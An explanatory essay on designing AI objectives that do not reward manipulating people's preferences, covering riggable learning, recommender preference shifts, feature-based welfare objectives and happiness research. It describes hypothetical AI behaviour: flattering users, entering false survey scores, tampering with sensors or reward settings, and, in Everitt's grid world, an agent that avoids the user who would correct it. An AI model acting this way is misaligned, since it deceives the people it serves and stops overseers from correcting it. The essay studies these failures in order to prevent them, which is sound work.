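An AI that learns what people want while it acts may be able to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who will adopt whatever career a parent recommends. Becoming a banker is worth 10 points and becoming a doctor is worth 1. A child who already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" can choose the career by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. The child would ask the mother even if that meant losing a point whichever career was right, because 10 − 1 = 9 is still more than 1.

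A process is unriggable if the AI's actions make no difference, on average, to the goal it ends up with. But an AI can still manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an AI will play white or black at chess, and its goal is to win with that colour. Before the flip, the AI can arrange for its goal to be that the other colour wins, while the coin still decides which side it plays. Each goal is still equally likely, so the process is still unriggable, but the AI is now rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

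Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend a stronger condition, that the learning process be uninfluenceable. This means that facts outside the AI's control determine the right goal, so the AI's actions can only reveal it. For example, if the child's parents always agree, asking either of them only reveals their opinion.

Any learning process can meet this condition if the AI learns from what would have happened without it. Suppose you tell an AI to pursue whatever goal is in an envelope an hour from now. It could put an easy goal in the envelope itself. If you instead tell it to pursue the goal that would have been there if nobody had switched it on, its own note is useless, because it contains no information about what would otherwise have been in the envelope. Similarly, an assistant could judge a retired man's week by the standards he would have had if he had never used it.

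The researchers tested this in a small grid world, where a simulated agent could walk to either parent, collect money as a banker or pick up a stethoscope as a doctor. The agent lost 0.1 points for each move. One agent learned its goal from the first parent it asked. The other used the answer the mother would have given by default, which the researchers treated as correct.

When both parents would have said "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided them. As long as it didn't ask, it counted both careers as equally likely to be right, so it took the money and expected ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 points. It earned −0.1 under the correct goal. The other agent went straight for the stethoscope and earned 0.9. An assistant would be doing the same thing as the ordinary agent if it avoided asking its user a question because it could guess the unwelcome answer.

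Designers using this method must define in advance what counts as a parent and what counts as asking. They can't easily correct these definitions later, because a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. The AI must also estimate what would have happened without it. For an assistant that people have used since childhood, there may be little evidence of what they would otherwise have wanted.

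### Penalising changes in preferences

Another way to discourage influence is to subtract points for it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues trained a model to predict how recommendations would change users' preferences. Designers can use such a model to test a recommender before releasing it, and to penalise changes beyond those they consider safe.

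Suppose one recommender would get 100 clicks and change its users' preferences by 30 units, while a second would get 90 clicks and change them by only 5. If each unit of change is penalised by one click, the second scores higher, by 85 to 70, but if the penalty is 0.2 clicks, the first scores higher, by 94 to 89. The designer has to decide how large the penalty should be and which changes should count as safe.

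The predictions depend on assumptions about how people choose. As Carroll and colleagues explain in their later paper, the recommender study tested its method on simulated users and inferred their preferences from their past behaviour, using a model of how preferences lead to choices that was assumed to be correct. Real people also click on things they don't value. A system that counted these clicks as preferences could class a reader's growing weakness for clickbait as a natural change in taste.

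### Ignoring gains from changed preferences

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove the reward for influence rather than penalising it. They call part of a situation, such as a person's political views, "delicate" if it is hard to say how it should be and easy to manipulate for the worse. The designer lets the AI pursue its goal but gives it no credit for results it achieves by changing the delicate part.

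The designer picks a default action and estimates how the person's preferences would develop if the AI took it. The AI then evaluates every other action as if the preferences would develop the same way. A recommender can still get credit for finding an article that suits a reader's existing tastes, but not for the extra clicks it would get by making those tastes more predictable.

In one example, a robot is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is worth 1 point and the short path 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the robot could push them into a river. An ordinary reward maximiser pushes the person in. Under the new objective, the robot evaluates the short path as if the person were still standing there, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the long path.

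But if the robot pushes the person into the river by accident, it will then take the short path. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility useful because it lets the robot respond to changes it didn't seek. It would be less welcome in Bob's case, because if a faulty recommendation turned him into a conspiracy theorist, a version of the method that used his current preferences as the baseline would keep recommending conspiracy theories.

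The researchers also tested their method in a simulation with ten kinds of user and ten kinds of article. Recommenders earned a point per click, users became more interested in whatever they saw, and satisfied users came back more often. Every ten steps, the most successful recommenders replaced the least successful ones. This selection favoured recommenders that had made their users more predictable, even though each point came from an immediate click. The new objective slowed the change in users' preferences without making recommendations meaningfully less accurate, and it added less than 15% to training time.

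But the preferences still changed, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat. Accurate recommendations had a stronger effect because they showed people the same topics more often. The method is safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that an AI with no reason to manipulate it is unlikely to damage it by accident. The users' preferences in Farquhar and colleagues' simulation were not stable. The researchers suggest that political views might be fairly stable, since these already withstand pressure from many directions, but they regard stability as hard to prove.

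Designers would also need a good causal model of how recommendations affect people. Over more than one step, experiments alone generally can't show how much of an action's effect on clicks comes from changing people's preferences. The researchers could calculate this because they had programmed the simulated users.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses a formal account of intention to prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if that outcome lies on a causal path from its decision to its utility. Cutting the path through people's preferences therefore means that the AI doesn't intend to change them, though it may still do so as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues place both this method and the penalties on preference shifts close to their natural shifts rule. Under that rule, the AI would still encourage Derek to become a poet, because his ambition would have remained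 the same without the AI.

### Hibbard's second design

Hibbard admitted that his original AI would modify people to be easier to satisfy, and in the same note he wrote that a new paper had superseded the idea. He described the new design in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012). It resembles Dolores's procedure, in which an AI asks models of people about possible futures, but Hibbard took more care over which version of each person would answer.

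The design has two stages. In the first, a learning system watches people talk to many separate AIs of roughly human ability. It uses these conversations to build a model of the world that includes everybody's values, and its only action is to report that model. Hibbard proves that no other action would improve its score, because the score depends only on how simply and accurately the model explains past observations.

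A second system then uses the model to act. It takes the model of each person as they are when the system starts work, runs it through an interactive simulation of a possible future, and uses it to rate that future from 0 to 1. The future person's own values don't enter the calculation, so the AI gains nothing by making them easier to satisfy. Hibbard recognised that using models of the future people to produce the ratings would repeat his earlier mistake.

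The designers also fix the list of people whose ratings count, which removes the incentive to create new people who are easily pleased. Getting rid of dissatisfied people would not help the AI, because models of their present selves would still rate the result. The AI gives more weight to raising low ratings than high ones. If it added up the square roots of the ratings, for example, raising someone from 0.1 to 0.2 would add 0.13, while raising someone from 0.8 to 0.9 would add only 0.05.

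This is a form of the initial-preference objective, but the judges can see more. Natural Bob could visit a future in which he has become a conspiracy theorist and rate it 0 for that reason. Ambitious Derek could meet the miserable poet he would become, though he might still decide that the poetry was worth it. In Carroll and colleagues' formal model, by contrast, a person scores the AI's actions and can express a view about personal change only indirectly.

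A fixed set of judges would become outdated as people changed and children were born. Hibbard therefore suggested that the AI periodically relearn everyone's values and update the list, though he acknowledged that letting its goal evolve could be risky. Relearning also brings back the retraining loop, since the AI may have changed the people whose values it relearns. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019), which compares his design with a book by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Hibbard still called it "an interesting question" how people today would value futures in which their values have changed.

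Hibbard argued that the second system would not cause human extinction, because every sane person would give extinction almost the lowest possible rating, but he did not claim to have proved the system safe. His argument is reassuring only if the models are accurate and the simulations show everything that matters. A short visit might not reveal a slow poison, and Hibbard conceded that the judges would be looking at a future rather than living in it. The design also needs far more computation than any real computer can provide, so nobody has been able to test it.

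### The same scores for manipulation and education

The table has no column for Diana, the tired woman whose AI trainer nudges her to exercise, because her scores are identical to Bob's. Each rule in the table therefore either gets Diana to exercise and converts Bob to conspiracy theories, or does neither.

A schoolboy might give the same scores. Before he learns to read music, he rates a lesson −100 and being left alone 10. Afterwards he loves music, so he rates a lesson 100 and being left alone −100. Most people would call the change education, and many would think his teachers were right to insist on the lessons.

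Carroll and colleagues use Bob and Diana to show that no formula of this kind can be right in general. Suppose the AI ought to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana. A formula that depends only on the possible states, the effects of actions and the people's scores must give the same answer in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong. Giving the AI more computing power or a longer horizon would not help.

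The description arguably leaves out what makes the cases different, which is that conspiracy theories are mostly false while exercise improves people's health. A designer could add such facts, or write a separate rule for each case. This works when there are few cases and people agree about them. But a social media system might influence people's hobbies, travel plans and party politics, and its designers can't anticipate and settle every case.

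Another suggestion is to use the person's true preferences, free of passing moods and mistakes. Carroll and colleagues reply that people's feedback mixes their preferences with false beliefs and temptation, among other things. To separate them, a designer would need either an accurate theory of human error or a person who makes no errors. Even then, someone might have different preferences at different times without ever being mistaken.

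We might do better by looking at how a change happened. We could ask whether the AI told the truth, whether the person could have refused, and whether they would still approve if they knew everything the AI had done. If the AI hid its purpose from Bob, that counts against converting him. But schoolchildren often can't refuse their lessons, and influenced Bob might approve of his conversion even after learning exactly how it happened. The answers are useful evidence, but people would still have to decide how much each one matters.

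According to Carroll and colleagues, designers must choose between systems that do little and systems that depend on contested judgements about acceptable influence. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another without a general theory of how a person ought to change. Teachers, for instance, work under rules that parents, governments and courts have argued over for generations, and pupils' ratings of their lessons have had little influence on those rules.

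## What would it mean to aim at what makes people happy?

A formula based only on people's scores treats Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories and Diana's exercise alike. An AI rewarded for people's health rather than their approval would have a reason to nudge Diana to exercise, but not to convert Bob.

A feature-based objective generalises this idea. The designer lists features that tend to make people happy, such as health, company and security, measures how much of each a person has, and multiplies each amount by a weight. The person's score is

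V = w₁·f₁ + w₂·f₂ + … + wₙ·fₙ

where fᵢ is the amount of feature i and wᵢ is its weight. Adding up everyone's V, or taking the average, gives a version of global utility.

The weights come from evidence that researchers collected before the AI started work, and the AI can't change them. In the German panel study, for example, a newly unemployed man rated his life about one point lower than he would have if he had a job, so a designer might give having a job a weight of 1. A feature-based objective still depends on people's reports, but only on those they gave before the AI could influence them.

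### Why changing people's answers earns nothing

A reward based on reports depends on the person's state and on what the person says about it. A feature-based objective takes the reward directly from the person's circumstances:

action → circumstances → reward

Circumstances still affect how people feel, and people may still fill in surveys, but neither their feelings nor their answers affect the reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) use diagrams of this kind in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* to work out what an AI has reason to influence. Influencing something can help the AI earn reward only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from the AI's action to its reward.

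Suppose that a regular social occasion is worth 1.5 points. The table shows what an assistant would gain from four ways of raising a retired man's rating of his week, which starts at 6:

| What the assistant does | Change in his rating | Change in his feature score |
|---|---|---|
| Finds him a lift to a weekly card game | +2 | +1.5 |
| Compliments him just before the survey | +2 | 0 |
| Persuades him to expect less from a week | +2 | 0 |
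| Enters a 9 on his behalf | +3 | 0 |

Planning further ahead makes no difference to the last three rows, because zero each week still adds up to zero over a hundred weeks. The sick widows near Calcutta, who rarely described their health as poor, would also count as needing treatment whether or not they complained.

This argument covers only changes that stay in a person's head. If the man's state affects his circumstances, the diagram has another path:

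action → state → circumstances → reward

The assistant could then gain by getting him to enjoy cards, since he would go to the game more often. Teachers and trainers routinely influence people this way. Unlike under the earlier objective, the assistant earns points for influencing him only if that leads to something on the designer's list. The diagram also has to include an arrow for every effect that exists in reality. Everitt and colleagues emphasise that their diagrams encode assumptions about cause and effect, and that a diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists.

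### Scoring the world instead of the signals

An AI learns about people's circumstances through signals such as sensor readings, messages and medical records. If the designer calculates the features directly from these signals, the AI can raise its score by tampering with them. For example, if the assistant measures company by the number of hours its microphone picks up voices in the man's living room, it could get a perfect score by leaving the radio on.

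One solution is to score the AI's model of the world instead of its sensor data. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, the AI researcher Abram Demski illustrates why with an AI that learns to build bridges from examples. If its goal depends on what its camera shows, it can succeed by playing a video of bridge-building in front of the camera. The designers could train it not to do this, but they can't foresee every such trick, especially if the AI keeps learning while its goal stays fixed.

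Demski therefore considers splitting the task. One part of the AI learns a model of its surroundings, aiming only to predict well. Another part learns which situations in that model count as building a bridge. The AI should now reject the video for the right reason, namely that the plan doesn't involve building a physical bridge. Such goals are called "environmental goals" because they concern the AI's surroundings rather than its observations. An assistant with such a goal would not count voices as company if it knew they came from the radio.

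Daniel Dewey proposed a related alternative to reinforcement learning, in which agents evaluate futures with a utility function instead of predicting a reward. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) developed the idea mathematically, starting from how he thinks about his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and uses this mental model to judge that they are reasonably happy. Because he cares about the dogs, he wants the model to be accurate. He suggests that an AI's utility function could refer to people's health, wealth or happiness. A very simple one would give 1 when a certain John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise.

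Other researchers had argued that several kinds of agent would choose to use a "delusion box", an imaginary device that lets an agent replace its observations with whatever it likes. Hibbard built a small mathematical example to show how an agent could avoid this. The agent earns 1 point whenever it correctly guesses a hidden yes-or-no variable, which it can predict by watching two related variables. Since the variables sometimes change at random, it has to keep watching. The agent chooses not to use the delusion box because its guesses would become less accurate and could end up no better than chance, which would earn only half a point per step on average.

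He proved this for the example but not for such agents in general. In a perfectly predictable world, an agent that had already learned an accurate model would lose nothing if it stopped looking.

A more serious difficulty is that the AI learns its goal from examples that people have to label. Demski points out that the AI might learn to aim for "situations that people labelled as bridge-building", which fits the examples at least as well as actual bridge-building does. More examples can't correct this, because nobody can label the same situation both positive and negative. Similarly, an assistant that learned what counts as company from labelled recordings might aim for whatever led the labellers to tick the box.

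A possible remedy is to ask people about imaginary cases in which nobody is labelling anything, such as two friends playing cards in a world without surveys. This would require the AI to explain its internal model in terms people can understand, which Demski regards as a large problem in itself.

### Lists of goods and capabilities

Designers also need to decide what belongs on the list. Amartya Sen proposed that we judge people's lives by their capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. In one of his examples, a person who is fasting and a person who is starving may eat equally little, but only the person who is fasting could choose to eat.

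Under a capability objective, the assistant would be rewarded once the man could easily get to the card game. The reward would be the same whether or not he went, so the assistant would gain nothing by pestering him. But capabilities are harder to observe than what people do. If he never goes, he may prefer his own company, or he may be too frightened to leave the house. To tell which, the assistant would have to estimate what would happen if he tried to go.

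The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities in *Creating Capabilities* (2011), including bodily health, play, and living with and caring about others. Sen declined to endorse a fixed list and thought societies should choose and weigh capabilities through public debate. Nussbaum's view doesn't fit a weighted sum very well, because she holds that everyone is entitled to a minimum of each capability and that plenty of one can't make up for a lack of another.

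A designer who has chosen a list of things that make people happy also has to choose how to combine them. If one person scores 10 for health and 0 for friendship, and another scores 5 for both, then with equal weights each has a total of 10. If everyone must have at least 3 of each, only the second person's life is acceptable. The United Nations' Human Development Index falls between these two methods. It multiplies its scores for length of life, education and income, then takes the cube root. With only two scores, the equivalent is a square root, which gives the first person √(10 × 0) = 0 and the second √(5 × 5) = 5.

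### A chatbot mode for long-term well-being

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply a similar idea to chatbots. They argue that companies should offer at least one widely available mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being, and let users choose whether to switch it on. For tasks such as coding and summarising, they would keep ordinary training on people's preferences.

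A company would check whether the mode worked by contacting willing users days or weeks after a conversation and looking for outcomes such as less regret, progress towards the user's goals, better relationships and more accurate beliefs. For larger studies, Anderson and colleagues recommend two established questionnaires, the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, which measures positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Companies would first use the follow-ups to evaluate the chatbot and later, if they proved valid, to train it.

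Their example is a user who repeatedly asks whether someone is romantically interested in them. A comforting answer may be reasonable each time and get a good rating, but weeks of such answers can stop the user from facing the truth. The cheapest way to train a chatbot to avoid this is to score each reply for behaviour that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to consider the other person's perspective. A more expensive way is to train a second model to predict, partway through a conversation, how things will eventually turn out, and to use its predictions as a reward. The most expensive way is to collect the actual outcomes and train the chatbot to prefer whole conversations that led to less regret or greater clarity.

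Critics may object that a chatbot trained this way would be paternalistic. In reply, Anderson and colleagues propose letting users choose its role. A "concierge" would do what they ask, a "collaborator" would think with them, and a "coach" would challenge them. The chatbot would briefly explain its objections, and users could overrule it. Anderson and colleagues admit that default settings and labels could still steer people.

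The paper proposes such a mode but doesn't report a trial of it. It also combines the two objectives. Someone could check whether a user has stopped smoking without relying on the user's opinion, but regret and both questionnaires are self-reports. A coach can reduce a user's regret by helping them make a good decision, or by convincing them later that a bad decision was fine. Convincing them for several weeks is harder than getting a thumbs-up, but a chatbot that talks to the user every day could still do it.

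Slow outcomes are also hard to trace to their causes. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024), in *Positive AI*, note that well-being changes slowly while developers optimise AI systems in rapid cycles. If a company updates its chatbot every month and a user takes a year to make a close friend, any of twelve versions may have helped or hindered.

### Finding what people mean

An AI with a feature-based objective has to recognise the listed features in its own model of the world, which may not divide things up as people do. The AI researcher John Wentworth discusses this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. People never directly observe most of what they care about. For example, they infer from a friend's face that the friend is happy, and they want the friend to be happy, not merely to look happy. Statisticians call such an inferred quantity a latent variable.

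The friend's happiness is part of a person's model of the world, and the AI has a different model. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, or in the AI's model, correspond to the things in the person's model, and what "correspond" means. Wentworth considers this the main conceptual obstacle to alignment.

Sometimes nothing in the world corresponds to what a person cares about. A person might care about the happiness of ghosts, and if there are no ghosts, the AI could only make the person believe that ghosts are happy. Other concepts should be easier to match to something real. Even an alien could notice that trees form a recurring pattern and that it can learn about other trees by examining one. "Company" probably lies somewhere in between. A visit from a friend clearly counts, but people may disagree about a paid carer, a video call or a long conversation with a chatbot.

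Asking people to check the results doesn't solve the problem. In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows people pictures from several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. One world contains a genocide in a remote country, but the pictures don't show it, so people rank that world no lower than a similar one without a genocide. When people do see mass graves, they usually see them in pictures of news broadcasts, so the AI may learn that people object only to genocides that make the news. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead would help only if they could predict the consequences.

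Language models have learned many human concepts from text and can sensibly discuss whether a carer counts as company. That could make it easier to find the part of an AI's model that represents company. But an AI can understand a word without pursuing what it refers to, so the designer still has to reward actual company rather than anything a rater would mistake for it.

### Would a high-scoring life be good?

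In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin suggests a test for deciding which of a person's values an AI should learn to promote. The test is whether a life that scored highly by those values would be good for that person. He applies it using a list of goods summarised from the philosopher Guy Fletcher, which includes pleasure, happiness, friendship, virtue, knowledge, achievement and the development of one's abilities. He would also distrust any target that gave a high score to life in the experience machine or to direct stimulation of the brain.

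Reported satisfaction fails this test. Someone in the experience machine would report being very satisfied, although a hedonist might say that person's life really is good. The assistant that enters a false 9 is a clearer case, because no theory of welfare implies that the man benefits from a score he never chose and may never see.

Aiming at the features of a life that make people happy works better than aiming at satisfaction. A person with good health, real friends and plenty of knowledge has much of what is on Fletcher's list, and the experience machine would score badly because its imaginary friends would not count as company. But the result depends on which features the designer includes. A healthy, prosperous person who is rarely alone could still be miserable or have no say in how they live. The designer could respond by adding a feature, whereas an AI that maximises satisfaction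 could still influence people's answers even if the survey question were improved.

Butlin himself applies the test to a person's reward function, meaning what the person is innately disposed to find rewarding, such as food and some kinds of social contact. A life high in such rewards would probably include good relationships and little illness. It would also include knowledge if people find learning rewarding, as some psychologists and AI researchers believe. But if the reward is a signal inside the brain, an electrode could produce it. People may also have several reward functions, or none. These doubts are a reason to define features by what happens in a person's life rather than by the brain's response to it.

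Butlin's test concerns only lives that score highly. Most of an AI's choices would involve less extreme alternatives, such as whether to help someone take a better job far from their friends. Those choices depend on how much weight the target gives to things like work and friendship, so an AI whose target passes the test could still give bad advice on most days.

### Features inside the mind

Some of the conditions that make people happy are themselves states of mind. A designer can count a man's visitors, but whether he feels respected, secure or lonely depends on how he sees his situation. Fletcher's list has the same difficulty, since it includes pleasure and happiness. When such a feature is on the list, the reward again depends on the person's state:

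action → state → reward

The assistant could now gain by persuading the man that his neglectful son respects him. It would also need evidence of how he feels, but *The Pointers Problem Distilled* gives another person's inner experience of happiness as an example of data that nobody can obtain. In practice, the assistant would again rely on what he reports, along with how he behaves.

Small weights on such features offer less protection than one might expect. Suppose health has a weight of 1 and feeling respected a weight of 0.2. Improving the man's health by one point takes 2 units of effort, while flattery can make him feel one point more respected for 0.2 units. A unit of effort then adds 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 to the weighted total through health and 0.2 ÷ 0.2 = 1 through flattery, so the assistant will flatter him first. If the scale for respect stops at 10, the assistant will turn to his health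 once he reaches 10, so an upper limit restricts the damage better than a low weight does.

The designer could instead measure respect by the son's behaviour, such as whether he answers letters and keeps promises. That would remove the incentive to flatter, but a person can receive every outward sign of respect and still feel despised.

### When the weights change

Weights based on past evidence become outdated as people and their surroundings change. A conscientious designer would therefore repeat the surveys from time to time and calculate new weights. But if the people answering have used the AI for years, its influence can return by a longer route:

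action → state → report → weights → reward

Suppose an hour with friends has a weight of 3 in the first survey, and an hour of conversation with the assistant has a weight of 1. Arranging an hour with friends takes the assistant 2 units of effort, and an hour of conversation takes 1. Time with friends scores 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 points per unit of effort and conversation scores 1, so the assistant arranges time with friends. Over the years, its users come to enjoy the conversations more and miss their friends less, and in a new survey both have a weight of 2. Time with friends now scores 1 point per unit of effort and conversation scores 2, so the assistant keeps people talking to it.

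This could happen by accident, as in the retraining loop. An AI that anticipated the next survey would also have a reason to bring it about. Everitt and colleagues use the term "feedback tampering" for an agent's influence on how people train or update its reward function. They illustrate the problem in a small grid world where an agent should collect diamonds, but its initial settings mistakenly reward rocks. A user will correct the settings if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change them itself. What it does depends on its design:

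| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| It maximises whatever reward it will receive | Changes the settings so that rocks and diamonds both count, then collects both |
| It uses its current settings and considers how a correction would change its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| It uses its current settings and ignores the possibility that they will change | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds |
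| It tries to learn what the user really wants | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

An AI that planned like the agent in the second row might discourage its designers from running another survey. The agent in the third row has no incentive to prevent or cause a correction, although it could still change people's answers by accident. The last design gives the AI a reason to seek accurate information, but Everitt and colleagues warn that the AI might interrogate people forcefully to get it. The AI also needs a correct account of how people's answers relate to what they want, including when it has influenced those answers. It can't learn this from the answers alone.

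Designers could avoid the longer route by never updating the weights, but then they would hold people to the priorities of an earlier generation. They could also calculate new weights only from people who have never used the AI, which approximates Armstrong and colleagues' method of learning from what would have happened without the AI. But such people become harder to find as the AI spreads, and those who still avoid it may differ from its users in what makes them happy.

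## Do we know what makes people happy?

A designer who wants to score lives by their features has to know which features matter and how much. The 1.5 points for a weekly card game in the earlier example were invented. Real figures would have to come from research on happiness, much of which relies on surveys.

### What national surveys find

The *World Happiness Report*, an annual study, draws mainly on the Gallup World Poll. Each year the poll asks about 1,000 people in each country to picture a ladder, with the best possible life for them at 10 and the worst at 0, and to say where they stand. In the latest edition, Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026), in *International evidence on happiness and social media*, explain national averages by six factors. They use 2,365 yearly averages from 155 countries, going back to 2005, and fit a weighted sum much like the one in a feature-based objective.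 Their coefficients imply the following differences when the other five factors stay the same:

| Difference between countries | Difference in average life rating |
|---|---|
| Income per person is twice as high | +0.21 |
| Healthy life expectancy is 10 years longer | +0.35 |
| 10 percentage points more people have someone to count on | +0.28 |
| 10 points more are satisfied with their freedom to choose | +0.15 |
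| 10 points fewer see widespread corruption | +0.07 |
| 10 points more gave to charity than income would predict | +0.03 |

The last figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Together the six factors explain about 76% of the variation in national average life ratings. A designer who knew the six facts about one person might predict that person's rating less accurately, because most differences between individuals cancel out in a national average.

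The same factors explain only 43% of the variation in positive emotions and 35% in negative ones. Income and healthy life expectancy help explain life ratings but not how often people laugh or enjoy themselves. A designer who wanted to make people cheerful would therefore weight these factors differently from one who wanted them to rate their lives highly.

The list may also be incomplete. Latin Americans rate their lives about half a point higher than the formula predicts, and some researchers attribute this to their family and social life. Broad features can also hide opposite effects. Helliwell and colleagues found that 15-year-olds who spend more time online communicating or learning tend to be more satisfied, while those who spend more time on social media or games tend to be less so. An AI that scored "time online" would treat these activities the same.

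### Why these figures are not yet weights

Suppose men who play cards every week rate their lives a point higher than men who don't. Perhaps the games make them happier, or perhaps people invite cheerful men more often. Good health could also explain both the invitations and the ratings. So an AI that took a lonely, sick man to a weekly card game might raise his rating by much less than a point.

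Helliwell and colleagues urge caution about what causes happiness. They note that happier people tend to live longer and be more trusting, so happiness may affect the factors that are supposed to explain it. Unmeasured conditions may also explain some of the happiness attributed to those factors.

Another problem is that four of the six factors come from the same people who rate their lives. The researchers checked this by randomly splitting each country's respondents in half and using one half's answers about freedom, support, generosity and corruption to explain the other half's life ratings. The coefficients fell by less than 6%. This is good evidence that individual moods do not produce the result, although a national habit of giving favourable answers would affect both halves.

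The freedom factor is based on whether survey respondents say they are satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives, so it measures another kind of satisfaction. An AI rewarded for this answer could raise its score by persuading people to be content with few choices.

A feature's weight also depends on what else is on the list. When Helliwell and colleagues add positive and negative emotions to their formula, the weight for freedom falls from 1.55 to 0.73. They infer that much of freedom's apparent effect works through positive emotions. A designer who listed both freedom and positive emotions but kept the weight of 1.55 for freedom would count part of the benefit twice.

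Finally, figures for countries may not apply to individuals. Income does not help explain positive emotions in the national data, but it is associated with happiness among American workers. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Income Inequality in America Is Hurting Collective Happiness* describes research by Matthew Killingsworth, who collected 1.7 million reports from more than 33,000 workers of how they felt at the time. Average happiness rose linearly with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with the same increase in happiness. On this pattern, an extra $10,000 a year would add about seven times as much happiness for someone earning $25,000 as for someone earning $200,000.

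Something that makes individuals happier can lower total happiness. Upworthy's *A study across 66 countries identified 5 things the happiest communities have in common* reports on a survey of 97,220 people in which those who felt close to their local community tended to be happier. Yet countries that placed more emphasis on close in-group ties were less happy on average, possibly because people who trust only their own circle are less willing to trust strangers. These are correlations, but an AI that maximises global utility would need to know what happens when it strengthens such ties for everyone, not just for one person.

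### Testing popular advice

Experiments can show more about causes. If researchers choose at random who will be asked to be more sociable for a week, cheerful people are equally likely to end up in either group. But many older experiments on happiness had too few participants, and researchers could analyse the data in several ways and publish whichever result looked best.

The psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn therefore reviewed the evidence for the five pieces of advice they found most often in the media. They looked for studies with enough participants and for preregistered studies, whose authors publish their plan of analysis before they begin. Of more than 500 studies, only 57 met their standards, according to the What Works Centre for Wellbeing's *Growing a stronger evidence base for happiness* (2023). LAist's *The Science Of Happiness Sounds Great. But Is The Research Solid?*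 and Nautilus' *Bummer Popular Happiness Strategies Are a Bust* describe what those studies found:

| Advice | Results of the more rigorous studies |
|---|---|
| Express gratitude | Some short-term improvement in mood |
| Be more sociable | Better mood after talking to strangers or acting extroverted, but few studies |
| Exercise | Better mood after a single session in 12 large studies, no evidence of lasting gains, and no preregistered studies |
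| Meditate | No benefit in the one preregistered study; benefits in six of eight large studies, perhaps because participants met other people |
| Spend time in nature | Some benefit in four large studies, perhaps because participants expected it |

There is reasonable evidence that gratitude and sociability briefly improve people's mood, but no strong evidence that any of the five strategies makes people permanently happier. However, the What Works Centre for Wellbeing points out that weak evidence for a strategy is not evidence that it fails.

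A second review by Folk and Dunn covered other strategies too, but included only preregistered studies, which they found in 48 published papers. Scientific American's *Here's the Happiness Research that Stands Up to Scrutiny* describes one in which 71 adults spent a week acting bold and talkative while 76 others acted quiet and modest. The first group reported better moods, though natural introverts benefited less. In another study, people who performed acts of kindness for four weeks were no happier afterwards than people who listed their daily activities. The effects in preregistered studies were generally small.

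The evidence that generosity makes people happier is mixed. Folk and Dunn's second review supports spending money on other people, but *Prosocial spending encourages happiness* repeated a well-known 2008 experiment with a larger sample and found no significant difference using the original analysis.

Other researchers think Folk and Dunn set their standards too high. Puterman, Zieff and Stoner (2024), in *Strength of evidence for five happiness strategies*, criticise the first review's search terms, criteria and definition of happiness, and call its conclusions premature. The neuroscientist Geoffrey Bird told the Science Media Centre that researchers can combine small studies to estimate how well something works. According to a Dutch news report, Welingelichte Kringen's *Wetenschappers rangschikken 9 wellnessgewoonten*, one team did this with 183 randomised trials and nearly 23,000 participants.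 Exercise combined with a psychological technique ranked first, and the best interventions improved well-being by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations compared with doing nothing.

Combining small studies works well if researchers publish all of them. Suppose five small trials of a useless technique give results of +0.4, +0.2, 0, −0.2 and −0.4. Their average is zero, but if only the two favourable trials are published, the published average is +0.3. The larger estimates therefore deserve less trust than their number of participants would otherwise justify. Preregistration makes missing trials easier to notice.

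An experiment by Coles, Dang and colleagues (2026), *A multinational megastudy of the effects of gratitude practices on subjective well-being*, avoids much of this problem. It tested six brief gratitude exercises on 10,696 people in 34 countries. The exercises immediately improved positive emotions by 0.37 standard deviations and life satisfaction by 0.12. On a scale where ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, that would be about 0.7 and 0.2 points. The effects varied so much between countries that someone who tried the exercises in a randomly chosen country could expect an improvement only in positive emotions.

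Even if a gratitude exercise such as writing a letter of thanks reliably made people happier, it would change how they see their lives without changing their circumstances. Experiments that change people's circumstances are more useful for a feature-based objective.

### Giving people money

Researchers can randomly vary people's money more easily than any other circumstance. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the impact of cash transfers on subjective well-being*, McGuire and Kaiser combined 45 studies of 116,999 people in low- and middle-income countries. After two years on average, cash had raised subjective well-being by 0.13 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.18). This effect is smaller than the immediate effect of a gratitude exercise on mood, but there is much better evidence that it lasts.

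*Paying for Happiness* (Kilburn, Handa and colleagues, 2018) reports on one trial, which followed 3,365 very poor households in Malawi. Half of the village clusters received regular payments, and after 17 months the carers in households that received them were more satisfied with their lives. The researchers tested whether higher spending, better access to food, resilience or hope explained the gain, but none did on its own. Researchers can therefore know that money helps without knowing which of its effects a designer should add to an AI's list of things that make people happy.

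In one trial, anonymous donors gave $10,000 to each of 200 people in seven countries. Dwyer and Dunn (2022), in *Wealth redistribution promotes happiness*, compared the recipients with a control group and found a substantial increase in happiness. According to Susan Pinker's *How Happy Can a Windfall Make You?*, recipients in lower-income countries gained three times as much happiness as those in higher-income countries. Within a country, people earning $10,000 a year gained twice as much as people earning $100,000.

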